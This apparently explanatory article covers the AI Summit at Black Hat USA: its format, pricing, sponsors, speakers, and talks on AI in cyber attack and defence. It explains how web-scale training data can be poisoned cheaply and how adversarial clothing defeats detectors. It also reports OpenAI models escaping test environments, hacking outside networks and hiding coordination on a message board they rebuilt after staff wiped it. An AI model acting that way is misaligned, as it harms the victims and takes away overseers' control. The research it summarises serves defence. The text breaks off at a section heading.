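# The AI Summit at Black Hat USA: format, speakers and themes

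## What the summit is and how the day works

The AI Summit at Black Hat USA is a one-day conference on artificial intelligence and cybersecurity, held each August in Las Vegas. Informa, a British events and publishing company, runs it at the Mandalay Bay Convention Center during Black Hat USA, a yearly cybersecurity conference that began in 1997. The summit takes place the day before Black Hat's main research talks begin. The first edition was on 6 August 2024 and the second on 5 August 2025. Informa scheduled the third for 4 August 2026. Anyone who buys a pass can attend. *The AI Summit at Black Hat USA 2026* (AI Summit Series, 2026) lists the intended audience as chief information security officers (CISOs, the executives responsible for an organisation's security), IT managers, AI specialists and security engineers.

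Informa owns both Black Hat, now branded "Black Hat, by Informa", and The AI Summit Series, a group of business conferences on practical uses of AI. Informa started the series in 2016, when most AI conferences served researchers, and also runs it in London, New York and Singapore. Black Hat (2024) announced the joint event on 6 March 2024. Two months later, the AI Summit Series explained the reasons for it in *The AI Summit Debuts at Black Hat USA 2024, August 6* (2024). Rory Crone, a marketing director at Informa Tech, called the summit "a natural addition" to Black Hat, since business leaders faced growing security threats and needed to learn how to protect companies that use AI. The series added that AI had reached company boardrooms in 2023, and that no company could use it successfully without preparing for the security consequences.

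These reasons come from publicity, and the "partnership" that Informa announced was an arrangement between two parts of one company. Informa did not state the commercial motive. The AI series gained a security audience of some 20,000 people already in Las Vegas, and Black Hat gained another day of passes and sponsorships to sell. The series' page *About The AI Summit at Black Hat USA* dates the summit to 2023 but also counts 2026 as the third edition, which fits only a start in 2024.

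Black Hat soon took the format to its other conferences. In an October 2024 blog post, Black Hat (2024) promised AI Summits at SecTor, its Canadian conference, and at Black Hat Europe. Black Hat's *AI Summit* page for Singapore advertised a first Asian edition for 2 April 2025. In December 2025, Black Hat (2025) held an "AI Security Summit" in London, which it described as a debut.

From the start, the organisers have divided the subject into three parts: how attackers use AI, how security products use it, and how companies should secure the AI applications and models they run. For 2026 they added the risks of AI agents, which can use software tools and accounts to take actions as well as produce text, and the protection of the cloud services and graphics processors that AI runs on.

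### Where it sits in Black Hat week

Black Hat USA lasts six days, from Saturday to Thursday. It begins with the Trainings, hands-on technical courses that mostly take two or four days and end on Tuesday. The summits are also on Tuesday, so a student on a four-day course has to miss them. The Briefings, the research talks for which Black Hat is best known, are on Wednesday and Thursday. For 2026, Black Hat announced more than 100 each of Trainings and Briefings.

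The Business Hall, a trade exhibition with more than 400 security companies, runs alongside the talks. It opened on Wednesday in 2024 and 2025. According to Black Hat's *The Business Hall*, the 2026 hall opened at 4 p.m. on Tuesday, while the summit was still in session.

The AI Summit has always shared its Tuesday with other summits. In 2024 it ran alongside three other full-day summits: one for CISOs, one for start-up founders and their investors, and one run by the research firm Omdia. Black Hat (2025) added a summit on financial services the next year, and in June 2026 Black Hat announced a sixth summit, on healthcare. Each summit requires its own pass or invitation.

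The AI Summit contrasts most clearly with the CISO Summit, which is older, with its eleventh edition in 2025, and closed. According to the CISO Summit's page for that year, executives had to apply, and Black Hat reviewed every application and promised an answer within 30 days. It excluded journalists, as well as security vendors that did not sponsor the event. Discussion followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The AI Summit requires only a pass, and Black Hat has not advertised a confidentiality rule for it.

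Although the summit is open to reporters, not many have attended. Under the 2026 rules in Black Hat's *Media Registration*, a free press badge covers only the Briefings, the main conference keynotes and the Business Hall, so a journalist would have needed another way into the AI Summit. This may help explain why the summit has had little press coverage and why so much of the public evidence about it comes from Informa.

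Black Hat's review board selects the Briefings from submitted research, and a typical talk spends 30 or 40 minutes on a single attack or defence. *Your Complete Guide to Black Hat USA 2026, Las Vegas*, which Stephenson (2026) wrote for the password-manager company LastPass, lists that year's AI talks, including one on a botnet that spread through compromised AI infrastructure and another on how two researchers hacked the AI shopping assistant of a large American retailer. The Briefings have a whole track for AI, machine learning and data science, which Black Hat has recommended to people who want more AI in their week. The summit is broader and more managerial. It deals mainly with what companies should buy, build and worry about, and an advisory board of outside experts helps shape its programme.

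Briefings pass holders can watch recordings for a month after the event. Black Hat announced the first AI Summit as in-person only, so anyone who missed a session could not count on seeing it later.

### The day itself

The third edition was scheduled for 8 a.m. to 5.30 p.m. on the second level of the convention centre, according to a calendar entry, *The AI Summit at Black Hat USA*. The organisers have changed the day's arrangement from year to year, but every edition has included keynotes and panels.

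In 2024 the organisers announced keynotes, panel discussions and breakouts, which are smaller sessions on narrower subjects. The published highlights included an opening conversation between two technology executives about "the AI and digital revolution", a panel on the security of AI systems, and a breakout on defences against voice cloning, in which a fraudster uses AI to imitate a real person's speech. OpenAI's head of security was to give the closing keynote. Black Hat had also promised "hands-on practical sessions" in its first announcement.

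The 2025 edition had a firmer structure. The AI Summit Series' *The AI Summit Returns to Black Hat USA 2025 on August 5* described a programme that would open with keynotes and panels on a "headliner stage" and then split into two tracks of workshops, one strategic and one technical.

The series announced keynote sessions, expert panels and technical discussions for 2026. It did not mention tracks in that announcement, so it is unclear whether the 2025 division carried over.

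Companies that sell AI products demonstrate them in the AI Zone, an area of the Business Hall. In 2024 the organisers presented the zone as a feature of the summit that would follow "a day of stage talks", but the hall didn't open until Wednesday that year, so delegates who came only for the summit would not have seen it. The zone's larger audience was always the rest of Black Hat. The AI Summit Series' page for potential sponsors, *The AI Summit at Black Hat USA*, offered exhibitors in the zone an audience of more than 20,000 security professionals, many times the number at the summit.

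Delegates can also earn continuing professional education (CPE) credits. ISC2, an association that certifies security specialists, uses these credits to measure the ongoing training it requires of its members. Black Hat's *AI Summit* page for 2025 offered five credits for attendance, and the organisers offered the same in 2026. Black Hat reports the credits to ISC2 for delegates. Attending the CISO Summit also earns five credits. According to Stephenson's list, the two days of Briefings earn 14 credits and a four-day Training earns 32.

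### How many people attend

*The AI Summit at Black Hat USA 2024 Sells Out* (AI Summit Series, 2024) reported on 24 July 2024, thirteen days before the first edition, that every place had gone. The AI Summit Series was doubling the capacity, with more seats, breakouts and speakers. The report did not give the number of seats, and a sell-out means little without it. The closest available figure comes from Black Hat's brochure for the first edition, *The Ultimate Intersection of AI and Cybersecurity*, in which the organisers expected "more than 900 attendees". The brochure is undated, so the figure could refer to either the original capacity or the enlarged one.

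The same brochure breaks down AI Summit attendees by industry, with 40 percent from technology, 20 percent from financial services and 17 percent from security. Because the Las Vegas summit had not yet taken place, these percentages must describe either advance bookings or, more probably, the audience of the series' other conferences.

Firm attendance figures exist only for Black Hat as a whole. Black Hat (2024) reported more than 20,000 people on site at the 2024 conference, and Black Hat (2025) reported 20,000 "verified attendees" for 2025. S&P Global's *Black Hat and DEF CON Security Conferences* (2026) put the 2026 figure above 23,000. Black Hat confirmed in its two closing reports that the AI Summit had taken place, but gave no attendance figure for it.

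The remaining attendance figures come from the organisers, who published them to sell passes and sponsorships. In 2025 they invited sponsors to "mingle with 500+ senior executives and thought leaders". For 2026, their page for prospective sponsors advertised "over 500 C-suite executives and industry visionaries" and told delegates they could expect to meet more than 1,000 "elite cybersecurity leaders". A promotional entry for the 2026 edition on the financial news site Crowdfund Insider, *The AI Summit at Black Hat USA*, put the share of attendees "at the decision-making level" at 63 percent, without explaining who counted as a decision-maker. A reasonable estimate is several hundred to a thousand people a year, and even a thousand would be only about one in twenty of those who come to Black Hat.

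### What a pass costs and includes

The list price has more than doubled since the first edition, but the pass now includes more. In 2024 the pass cost $949 until 2 August and $1,049 after that. It covered the summit but not the Business Hall, so delegates needed a Business Hall pass as well to visit the AI Zone. The 2025 pass covered the conference and lunch. Black Hat's *Pass Comparison* shows that the hall still required a separate Business Pass, although the CISO Summit pass already included hall access. *The AI Summit at Black Hat USA*, from the AI Summit Series, listed the 2026 Summit Pass at $2,499, including lunch, a cocktail reception and three days in the Business Hall.

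Stephenson's guide, dated 29 June 2026, lists a lower price of $1,899 for a Summit Pass. She noted that Black Hat's prices depend on how early a person registers, so the two figures may come from different weeks of the sale. The table shows both figures alongside prices for the other passes. The 2024 Briefings prices are from Black Hat's *Registration* page.

| Pass | List price | Business Hall |
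|---|---|---|
| AI Summit, 2024 | $949, later $1,049 | Not included |
| AI Summit, 2026 (AI Summit Series) | $2,499 | Three days |
| Any one summit, 2026 (Stephenson) | $1,899 | Three days |
| Business Pass, 2026 (Stephenson) | $799 | Three days |
| Briefings, 2024 | $2,599 early, $2,799 regular | Two days |
| Briefings, 2026 (Stephenson) | $2,799 | Three days |

Subtracting the $799 that the hall cost on its own gives a rough 2026 summit price of $1,700 by the organisers' figure or $1,100 by Stephenson's. That is about 62 percent or about 5 percent more than the later 2024 price of $1,049, and the reception accounts for some of the rise. The summit's price has risen more clearly relative to the regular pass for two days of Briefings. In 2024 a day at the summit cost well under half as much as that pass. In 2026 it cost two thirds as much by Stephenson's figures, and nearly nine tenths as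 much at the price on the organisers' page.

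## Who chooses the programme, who speaks and who pays

Delegates pay to attend the summit, and security and AI companies pay to sponsor it. Many of these sponsors also have representatives who speak there. Informa draws up the programme with advice from an outside board and also sells the sponsorships, so it decides what delegates hear while earning money from companies that want to address them. It has published the names of its advisers, its sponsors and some of its speakers, but not how it chooses who speaks.

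### The advisory board

For the first edition Informa appointed a chairperson, Dave DeWalt, who founded the investment firm NightDragon, and its announcements that year did not mention a board. The following year Black Hat introduced six advisers:

- Jyotirmay Gadewadikar, chief scientist for AI and systems engineering at Mitre, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government
- Rosalia Hajek, CISO of the golf and leisure company Topgolf Callaway Brands
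- Nathan Hamiel, who leads research at the security company Kudelski Security
- Clay Lin, CISO of the World Bank Group from 2008 until March 2025
- Matthew Martin, founder of the security firm Two Candlesticks
- Victoria Westerhoff, who manages a Microsoft team that attacks the company's riskiest generative AI products before launch to find their flaws

Only Hamiel and Westerhoff stayed for the third edition. The AI Summit (2026) announced three new members. Vijay Bolina came from the British Cabinet Office's Government Cyber Advisory Board, and Bogdan Grigorescu was a senior technical lead at the insurer Direct Line Group. Will Pearce was chief executive of Dreadnode, which builds tools for attacking and testing AI systems.

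Hamiel also sits on the review board that selects the Briefings, where he leads the AI track. He has therefore had a say in both Black Hat's AI research talks and its AI business event.

The advisers' influence is harder to establish. According to The AI Summit's *Advisory Board*, members "provide insights on themes, speakers, and experiences". Elsewhere the AI Summit Series described them as "driving the Summit's agenda", which suggests far more control. The first description is more plausible, since Informa has never said that the board can reject a session, let alone one from a sponsor. Informa also hasn't said who makes the final choice of speakers or how many places it reserves for sponsors.

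### What sponsors get

Some sponsors speak at the summit. In *Become a Sponsor*, written for the 2024 conference, Black Hat told companies they could "speak alongside industry leading experts" on the day of the summits, and it included the AI Summit among the events on offer.

The clearest evidence of a link between paying and speaking concerns the title sponsor, which pays for the most prominent place at an edition. The 2026 title sponsor was TrendAI, the security company Trend Micro's business for large organisations. In an early version of its *Black Hat USA 2026*, TrendAI wrote that "as Title Sponsor" it would be "at the heart of the conversation throughout the day", and invited readers to its opening keynote, a longer session and its booth. In 2024 the title sponsor was World Wide Technology (WWT), which sells and installs technology for large organisations. According to WWT, its chief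 executive, Jim Kavanaugh, gave the first keynote with Bartley Richardson of the chipmaker NVIDIA. In 2025 the presenting sponsor was Protect AI, which sells software for securing AI systems, and The AI Summit announced that two Protect AI staff would open the conference.

The main sponsor has had the opening slot at all three editions, which is probably not a coincidence. For 2025 and 2026, this is based on the announcements.

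Black Hat does not make public whether smaller sponsors also receive speaking places. Black Hat (2026) asks companies interested in sponsoring the 2027 conference to fill in a form, and sends the details privately. Informa has been more open about its London conference. The AI Summit London's *2026 Sponsorship & Partnership Opportunities* lists eight packages priced from £16,000 to £137,300. The benefits include a keynote on the main stage, places on panels, and solo talks on specialist tracks, one of which covers AI and cybersecurity. Sponsors can also buy "lead capture" from their speaking slots, which gives their sales teams details of potential customers in the audience.

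London is a larger event with its own exhibition, so its prices don't reliably indicate those in Las Vegas. But the brochure shows that the series normally sells stage time. Rory Crone and Caroline Hicks, who have spoken for the organisers of the Las Vegas summit, both appear on the London team.

The AI Summit Series named five sponsors in May 2024, including WWT, and had eleven by late July. Black Hat listed 23 for 2025. The organisers had announced twelve by mid-May 2026: TrendAI as title sponsor, three "diamond" sponsors, four "platinum" and four "gold". Trend Micro is the only company to have sponsored every edition.

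Most of these companies sell security products. In 2025 Crogl, Intezer, Dropzone AI and Prophet Security offered software that uses AI to investigate security alerts, a job human analysts usually do. Noma Security, Cranium AI and WitnessAI sold products to monitor and control the AI systems companies run themselves. A few sponsors had broader businesses, including Lockheed Martin, an arms manufacturer, and Docker, which makes tools for software developers.

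### The speakers whom the organisers announced

The organisers promoted nine speakers in July 2024 and nine in July 2025. In June 2026 Black Hat named three for the third edition. The table groups these 21 people by type of organisation. A dagger (†) marks a speaker whose employer sponsored the same edition.

| Type | July 2024 | July 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Kathleen Fisher (DARPA); Florence Lewine (Department of Homeland Security) | Apostol Vassilev (National Institute of Standards and Technology) | None |
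| Companies and hospitals that use AI | None | Rosalia Hajek (Topgolf Callaway Brands) | Krista Arndt (St. Luke's University Health Network); Hima Ganga Yarlagadda (CVS Health); Eric Huber (TD Bank) |
| AI developers and chipmakers | Matthew Knight (OpenAI); Bartley Richardson (NVIDIA) | None | None |
| Security and technology vendors | Rachel Jin (Trend Micro)†; Jim Kavanaugh (WWT)† | Ian Swanson and Dan McInerney (Protect AI)†; Chuck Herrin (F5)†; Niv Braun (Noma Security)†; Nathan Hamiel (Kudelski Security) | None |
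| Investors | Dave DeWalt (NightDragon)† | None | None |
| Researchers and consultants | Nancy Morgan (Ellis Morgan Enterprises); Mishaal Khan (author and security consultant) | Jyotirmay Gadewadikar (Mitre); Jess Burn (Forrester) | None |

The 2024 list was weighted towards people with US government experience. Fisher ran an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and Morgan had been chief data officer for the US intelligence agencies. More than half of the people on the 2025 list worked for security vendors. All three people on the 2026 list worked for organisations that use AI, two in healthcare and one in banking. Black Hat promoted its healthcare and finance summits in the same announcement, which may have influenced the choice.

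### How many speakers came from sponsors

Sponsors supplied three of the nine speakers named in the organisers' publicity in July 2024, four of the nine in July 2025 and none of the three in June 2026. These figures can't show a trend, because the organisers wrote the lists to sell passes and had good reason to put well-known names and public officials first. The last list is also very short, and other accounts show that each year's publicity left out some speakers from sponsors.

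Ted Bailey, founder and chief executive of Dataminr, spoke at the 2024 summit. Dataminr, whose software detects breaking events in public data, was a sponsor. SiliconANGLE's *Defense leads in race to secure AI* (2024) quoted his presentation. It also quoted Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA who by then worked for SentinelOne, a security vendor that did not sponsor the summit.

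The 2025 list was also incomplete for a panel on "real-world AI security challenges". F5, which sells application security, published all seven panellists' names. Three came from sponsors (F5, Intezer and Noma Security) and three from the advisory board (Gadewadikar, Hajek and Martin). F5 gave no employer for the seventh, Robin Purnell. Rachel Jin of Trend Micro was also due to give a keynote, according to a session listing from TrendAI. With these additions, at least six of the 13 known speakers in 2025 came from sponsors.

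Advisers filled many of the remaining places. Seven of the nine people in the July 2025 announcement worked for a sponsor or sat on the board. The exceptions were Burn, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, and Vassilev, a government researcher.

The count of zero for 2026 is the most misleading. In a later version of its page, TrendAI listed its own global CISO in the 9.30 a.m. keynote, alongside experts from Anthropic, NVIDIA and Amazon Web Services (AWS). In its Crowdfund Insider entry, the AI Summit Series promised experts from five organisations. Microsoft and Dreadnode employed members of the advisory board, and TrendAI, Crogl and GTB Technologies were sponsors.

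### The conflict of interest and the case for the organisers

A company that sells protection against a danger gains when customers take that danger seriously. The organisers have used this commercial interest to sell sponsorships. Black Hat invited sponsors for 2025 to "shape the narrative of AI security alongside industry pioneers", and the AI Summit Series offered sponsors for 2026 the chance "to define the future of AI security".

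A sponsor's talk can closely match the products it sells. TrendAI's 2026 keynote was to start from the claim that AI can now find and exploit software flaws faster than most security teams can patch them, so patching alone is no longer enough. On the earlier version of its page, TrendAI sold "virtual patching", which blocks attacks on a flaw before the software's maker has fixed it, and promised customers cover "96 days before a patch exists". It also advertised a partnership with Anthropic, one of the companies that would join it on stage.

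DeWalt had a similar interest in 2024. His firm invests in security companies and sponsored the summit. According to SiliconANGLE, he argued there that spending on AI security had to catch up with spending on AI.

Sponsorship is more likely to distort the choice of subjects than the accuracy of what speakers say. Security vendors see many attacks, and their warnings can be accurate even when they are good for business. But sponsors have little reason to talk about precautions that nobody sells, such as not connecting an AI system to sensitive data.

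Companies that criticise the industry can also use the criticism to promote their own services. After the 2024 conference, World Wide Technology complained about hype in the Business Hall and wrote that "only a select few vendors" had backed their claims with solid evidence. It then recommended careful vetting of the kind it does in its own testing facility.

The organisers can reasonably answer the charge that sponsors control the programme by pointing to who their advisers work for. Only one of the six advisers in 2025, Westerhoff of Microsoft, worked for a listed sponsor. None of the five advisers in 2026 worked for a sponsor announced by May. The advisers' independence has limits, since two of their employers, Kudelski Security and Dreadnode, sell security services or tools, but neither company paid for a place at the summit.

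Public officials, who have no product to sell, have also spoken. Mitchell (2024), in *CISA, DARPA officials see cyber advantages among the risks*, reported that officials at the first edition discussed their worries about a "rush to market" with AI products that nobody had fully checked for security weaknesses. They were criticising companies that sell AI, but the criticism would also have suited the sponsors that sell AI security.

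The best evidence in the organisers' favour is a 2025 panel called "Debunking AI Myths & Misconceptions". The AI Summit announced that Hamiel, Burn and Vassilev would use it to separate hype from reality for security managers. None of them worked for a sponsor, and Vassilev's institute publishes technical standards and guidance.

This defence works better for the panels, which have put advisers and officials next to vendors, than for the most prominent solo slots. The 2024 keynotes were also mixed, with Fisher and OpenAI's Knight listed alongside WWT and Trend Micro. But the main sponsor has kept its place at the start of the day. In 2025, Protect AI was to open the day, and Trend Micro had a keynote later that morning.

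### Changes between the announcement and the day

The published programme can also change before the event. In May 2024 the AI Summit Series announced a fireside chat, an informal interview on stage, with Robert Costello, chief information officer of CISA. He was not on the July list. In their coverage of the conference, Mitchell and SiliconANGLE instead quoted or named Lisa Einstein, whom CISA had just appointed as its chief AI officer. Her appointment may explain the change.

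Sessions have also changed. In May 2024 Morgan was due to join a panel on AI as "both sword and shield", but by July she was due to moderate one on keeping AI systems secure. TrendAI first advertised an "expert-led deep-dive session" for 2026, then replaced it on its page with a challenge in which participants would defend an application running on Bedrock, Amazon's service for building with AI models.

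Accounts written after the 2024 edition confirm that four of the nine people on the July list spoke: DeWalt, Fisher, Kavanaugh and Richardson. The announcement is still the only evidence for the other five, including Knight, who was due to close the day.

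## What speakers said about AI in attack and defence

The organisers have promoted the summit with the idea that AI helps both attackers and defenders. In its publicity for 2025, the AI Summit Series called AI a "dual-edged sword". For 2026, it wrote that AI powered detection and response but also made attacks faster and more sophisticated. The organisers did not say in either description which side gains more, but speakers at the first edition were more willing to do so. Most of the published quotations on the subject date from that day in 2024, so they describe AI as it was more than two years ago.

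### Who was ahead in 2024

Chris Krebs, the former head of CISA, gave the most optimistic assessment of how the two sides used AI, saying that "the defense is winning". According to SiliconANGLE, he argued that some advanced defensive tools already worked, while hackers employed by governments were still experimenting.

Krebs, who worked for a security vendor, was making a narrow claim. He was comparing attackers' and defenders' use of AI when attackers had barely begun to use it, and he was not quoted as saying that companies suffered fewer break-ins.

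The defensive tools of the time mostly saved analysts' effort. Alex Stamos, a colleague of Krebs, told SiliconANGLE in a separate interview that an analyst could ask in ordinary English for every laptop that had contacted a Russian address in the past day. At the summit, Ted Bailey of Dataminr described generative AI that explains the signals other AI systems detect. Dataminr's software had done this in July 2024, when it summarised early social media posts about the CrowdStrike outage, a worldwide failure of Windows computers. That was useful, but a faulty software update caused the outage, so the example doesn't show that AI was beating attackers.

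Dave DeWalt was more worried. He told the summit that investors had put $67 billion into AI over the previous 12 months and about $300 million into securing it, a ratio of about 220 to 1.

As an investor in security companies, DeWalt had a financial interest in the argument, and SiliconANGLE gave no source for either figure. The ratio also can't show how large the shortfall was, because AI investment covers expensive chips and data centres, and companies pay for some AI security out of their general security budgets. It does suggest that investors gave AI security a low priority in 2024.

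Lisa Einstein of CISA said she was concerned that people were rushing AI products to market without testing their safety and security. SiliconANGLE didn't specify where at Black Hat she said this, but Mitchell reported the same worry from the summit. Einstein's warning is compatible with Krebs's optimism, because defenders could be using AI better than attackers even as companies gave attackers more untested products to break into.

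### The sweater that hides its wearer

Kathleen Fisher of DARPA gave two examples of attacks on AI itself. The Washington Times (2024) reported both in its account of GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), a DARPA programme that studied how to fool AI systems in order to defend them. One was a colourful sweater that acts as an "invisibility cloak" against AI surveillance. The other was a way to plant data in an AI model's training material for $60. The original research supports more limited versions of both examples than the newspaper described.

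In *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), Wu, Lim and colleagues at the University of Maryland and Facebook AI designed the sweater's pattern to defeat object detectors. These programs find people and things in an image and draw a box around each one.

A detector scores many overlapping boxes. A high score means that a box probably contains an object. The program keeps the highest-scoring box for each object and discards the duplicates. A person is difficult to hide because if a pattern lowers the score of one box, the program uses another. The pattern has to lower the score of every box that overlaps the person.

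To find a pattern that could do this, the researchers started with a rectangle of random coloured pixels and 10,000 photographs containing people. A computer pasted the rectangle onto each person, varying its size, angle and brightness to imitate real conditions, and ran the detector. It then adjusted the pixels to lower the detector's scores and repeated this many times.

The detector treated a score above zero as a sign of a person. The penalty for each box was the square of the amount by which its score exceeded −1, so boxes that scored below −1 added no penalty. The computer adjusted the pattern to make the total penalty as small as possible. Aiming for −1 rather than zero left a margin of safety.

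The pattern worked well on digital images. On unaltered pictures of people, a detector called YOLOv2 scored 63.6 percent for average precision, a standard measure of accuracy. Covering part of the body with a plain grey rectangle cut the score to 48 percent, and the trained pattern cut it to 10.7 percent.

The clothes were less reliable. Wu and colleagues photographed a person in patterned shirts at ten locations. Sweatshirts with the pattern designed for YOLOv2 hid the wearer from that detector about half the time, but worked poorly against other detectors. To find out why patterns were less effective in the physical world, the researchers stuck paper patches onto printed photographs and photographed the results. These patches did only slightly better than large posters, so the researchers mainly blamed the camera's processing and compression of the image.

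A later project, *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020), reported much better results from clothes designed to allow for wrinkles and changes of angle. Its success rate reached 100 percent when the wearer stood still and 77 percent when they moved. But it also attacked YOLOv2, which was about seven years old when Fisher spoke.

The research shows that someone who knows which detector a camera uses can design clothing that often defeats it, although people nearby can still see the wearer clearly. The Washington Times overstated this finding when it wrote that "cutting-edge" surveillance systems could not detect the pattern.

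### Planting training data for $60

The $60 figure matches a calculation in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). The paper studies data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful examples to the data an AI model learns from. Will Pearce, one of the co-authors, later became an adviser to the summit.

Some large collections of training images are lists of web addresses with a caption for each, and anyone who wants to train a model has to download the pictures. By then, some of the domain names have expired. An attacker can buy one and put a different picture at the listed address. Anyone who downloads the collection afterwards gets the attacker's picture with the original caption.

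Carlini and colleagues worked out which expired domains would give an attacker the most images for the money. They found that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of the images in either of two collections, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images.

Even a much smaller number of images can change how a model behaves. When the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result, it misclassified a chosen picture 60 percent of the time. In a second test, also with 1,000 images, they made a safety filter label a chosen picture as unsuitable more than 90 percent of the time. Both tests assumed the attacker had a budget of $1,000, since the attacker would need domains whose images had suitable captions.

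The researchers bought some expired domains, returned an error message to every request, and counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have corrupted. They did not poison any data that other people used. They looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack and found none.

The $60 was the price of interfering with collections of captioned images, but The Washington Times reported that hackers could use the method to "override" large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The same research paper describes a separate attack on text from Wikipedia, which many language models learn from. Wikipedia regularly publishes a copy of all its articles, and it copies them in such a predictable order that an attacker can work out to the minute when a particular page will be copied. A false edit made just before then will stay in the published copy,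 even if a volunteer removes it from the live page a few minutes later. It is unclear whether Fisher or the newspaper combined the two attacks.

Maintainers of image collections can defend them fairly easily by publishing a digital fingerprint of each original image, so that anyone who downloads the collection can reject images that have changed. Six of the ten collections in the study adopted this check after the researchers alerted their maintainers. The check also rejects images that have changed harmlessly, such as those a website has resized.

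Fisher also planned to talk about AI as a defence. Before the summit, she told podcast hosts Martin and Ciappelli (2024), in *AI Summit Keynote*, that a main subject would be DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. Teams in the competition built systems that combined AI with older methods of analysing code to find flaws in real open-source software and suggest repairs. An earlier DARPA contest had used software written for the event. Fisher stressed the repairs because organisations already had large numbers of flaws and lacked the resources to fix them.

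### Digital twins, phishing and cloned voices

The 2024 keynote by Bartley Richardson and Jim Kavanaugh was about how AI and automation could change the way companies deal with cyber threats, according to NVIDIA (2024). Richardson said the world was "not that far away" from being able to make a digital twin, or virtual replica, of each of the hundreds of people at the summit. Kavanaugh suggested uses in health care. In another presentation, Gaurav Banga of the security company Balbix demonstrated an AI assistant that showed a technician how to fix a problem and an executive what it could cost.

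Kathryn Knerler, the CISO for the US intelligence agencies, said that a digital twin or assistant would be a great target for someone planning "the perfect phishing attack", according to The Washington Times. In phishing, a criminal sends a message to trick someone into revealing information. The most convincing messages draw on knowledge of the victim's language and habits, which takes time to collect. A digital twin could hold all of it in one place, and AI could help an attacker target thousands of people this way.

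Knerler was describing a possibility, but attackers could use AI without digital twins. At the main Black Hat conference a year later, Ian Paterson, chief executive of the security company Plurilock, told IT Brew that AI had already helped increase the number of well-written phishing messages in many languages (*At Black Hat, security pros say defenders have AI edge against adversaries*, 2025).

Journalists do not appear to have reported what speakers said in the 2024 breakout on voice cloning. The closest remarks on record are Fisher's about deepfakes, convincing AI-made imitations of real people. She said that her office had worked on them before the term existed, and that DARPA was now trying to bring its detection technology to market, as Congress had instructed.

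### Confidence in 2025

Little of what speakers said on this theme at the 2025 summit reached the press. SiliconANGLE's *Bad code, malicious models and rogue agents* (2025) quoted two speakers, mainly on the separate problem of securing AI systems. Alice (2025), a vendor's blog, reported the message that "AI does tasks, not jobs" without naming who said it, and explained that AI was good at specific work such as searching enormous amounts of data. This was a more modest claim for AI in defence than Krebs's the year before.

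At the main conference the next day, Mikko Hypponen, a security researcher since 1991, took a view much closer to Krebs's, saying that AI was one of the few fields in which defenders were ahead. He pointed to AI's growing record of finding zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. IT Brew cited a project at the University of California, Berkeley, in which AI models found 15 zero-days in 188 large open-source code bases.

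This was good evidence of what AI could do, but weaker evidence that defenders would benefit most, because attackers can exploit a flaw if they find it before defenders repair it. Paterson thought attackers had the advantage because they had no compliance department to slow them down. Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, expected AI to help defenders shut down attacks quickly, but said they would need time to trust it.

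### Attacks without a human operator

Accounts of Black Hat in August 2026 come mainly from the main conference, and no one seems to have reported what speakers said at that year's summit. The day after the summit, two OpenAI employees explained how the company's models had attacked other organisations, which was the most serious challenge to the idea that defence was winning.

OpenAI had disclosed in late July that two models had escaped from their testing environments and used zero-days to break into several networks, including one belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had spent months helping one another complete test tasks by sharing information on a message board they had created inside the company's systems. Staff discovered the board only after an outage on 4 July. They wiped the affected system,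 but the models built another board within days.

OpenAI's Michael Dalton said that fully automated attacks "are real now" and predicted that criminals would soon use groups of AI agents deliberately. The incident showed that AI models could break into real companies without a human directing each step, but not that criminals could already do the same, since the models belonged to a leading developer and ran on its own computers.

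Other people at Black Hat that week also worried about the speed of attacks. Mastercard (2026) reported that Levi Gundert of Recorded Future, its cyber threat intelligence company, told an audience that defenders had six to 12 months before attacks would overwhelm them. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said companies would need AI in their defences to keep up. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) quoted her but did not specify whether she spoke at the summit or the main conference. It also reported advice to automate common defensive tasks that staff could easily undo, and to keep human approval for riskier ones.

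### What happened by the end of 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency with no product to sell, soon suggested why attackers might gain more from AI. Dave Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, argued that an attacker's AI can easily tell whether an attack has worked, because it either gets into the system or it doesn't, while defence rarely provides such a clear signal. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reported his argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

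Defenders also have more to lose from mistakes. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, but a badly chosen defensive action can shut down the system it was meant to protect. Someone therefore has to consider each action and take responsibility for it, which slows defenders down. Chismon thought defenders could start with safer uses, such as summarising threat reports, but could not yet rely on AI to defend a network by itself.

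When Chismon wrote this in September, attacks had not yet risen to match AI's new abilities. Software makers were issuing patches at record rates, partly because AI was finding so many flaws. Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that, as of early November, experts had still not seen attackers exploit flaws at a correspondingly higher rate.

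By 24 November the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that organisations in several sectors had reported attackers using AI agents built on security-testing tools. The agents worked quickly, searched thoroughly and cost little to run.

But the agency also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future tools might be quieter. Krebs's claim may have been fair in August 2024, but by late 2026 it was no longer true of AI against AI in general, because attackers could let their agents work freely while defenders still had to supervise theirs. Companies with good basic security could still stop most of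 the attacks, but those that had put off basic repairs had much less time to make them.

AI was still getting better at cyberattacks. On 1 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, even though the institute had not planted a flaw for them to find. The NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours.

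## What companies were told about securing generative AI and agents

The summit has also covered how companies should protect the AI they run. Most of the recorded advice comes from 2025 and concerns AI agents. Speakers told companies not to trust their AI and to limit what agents could access.

### Why agents are harder to secure than chatbots

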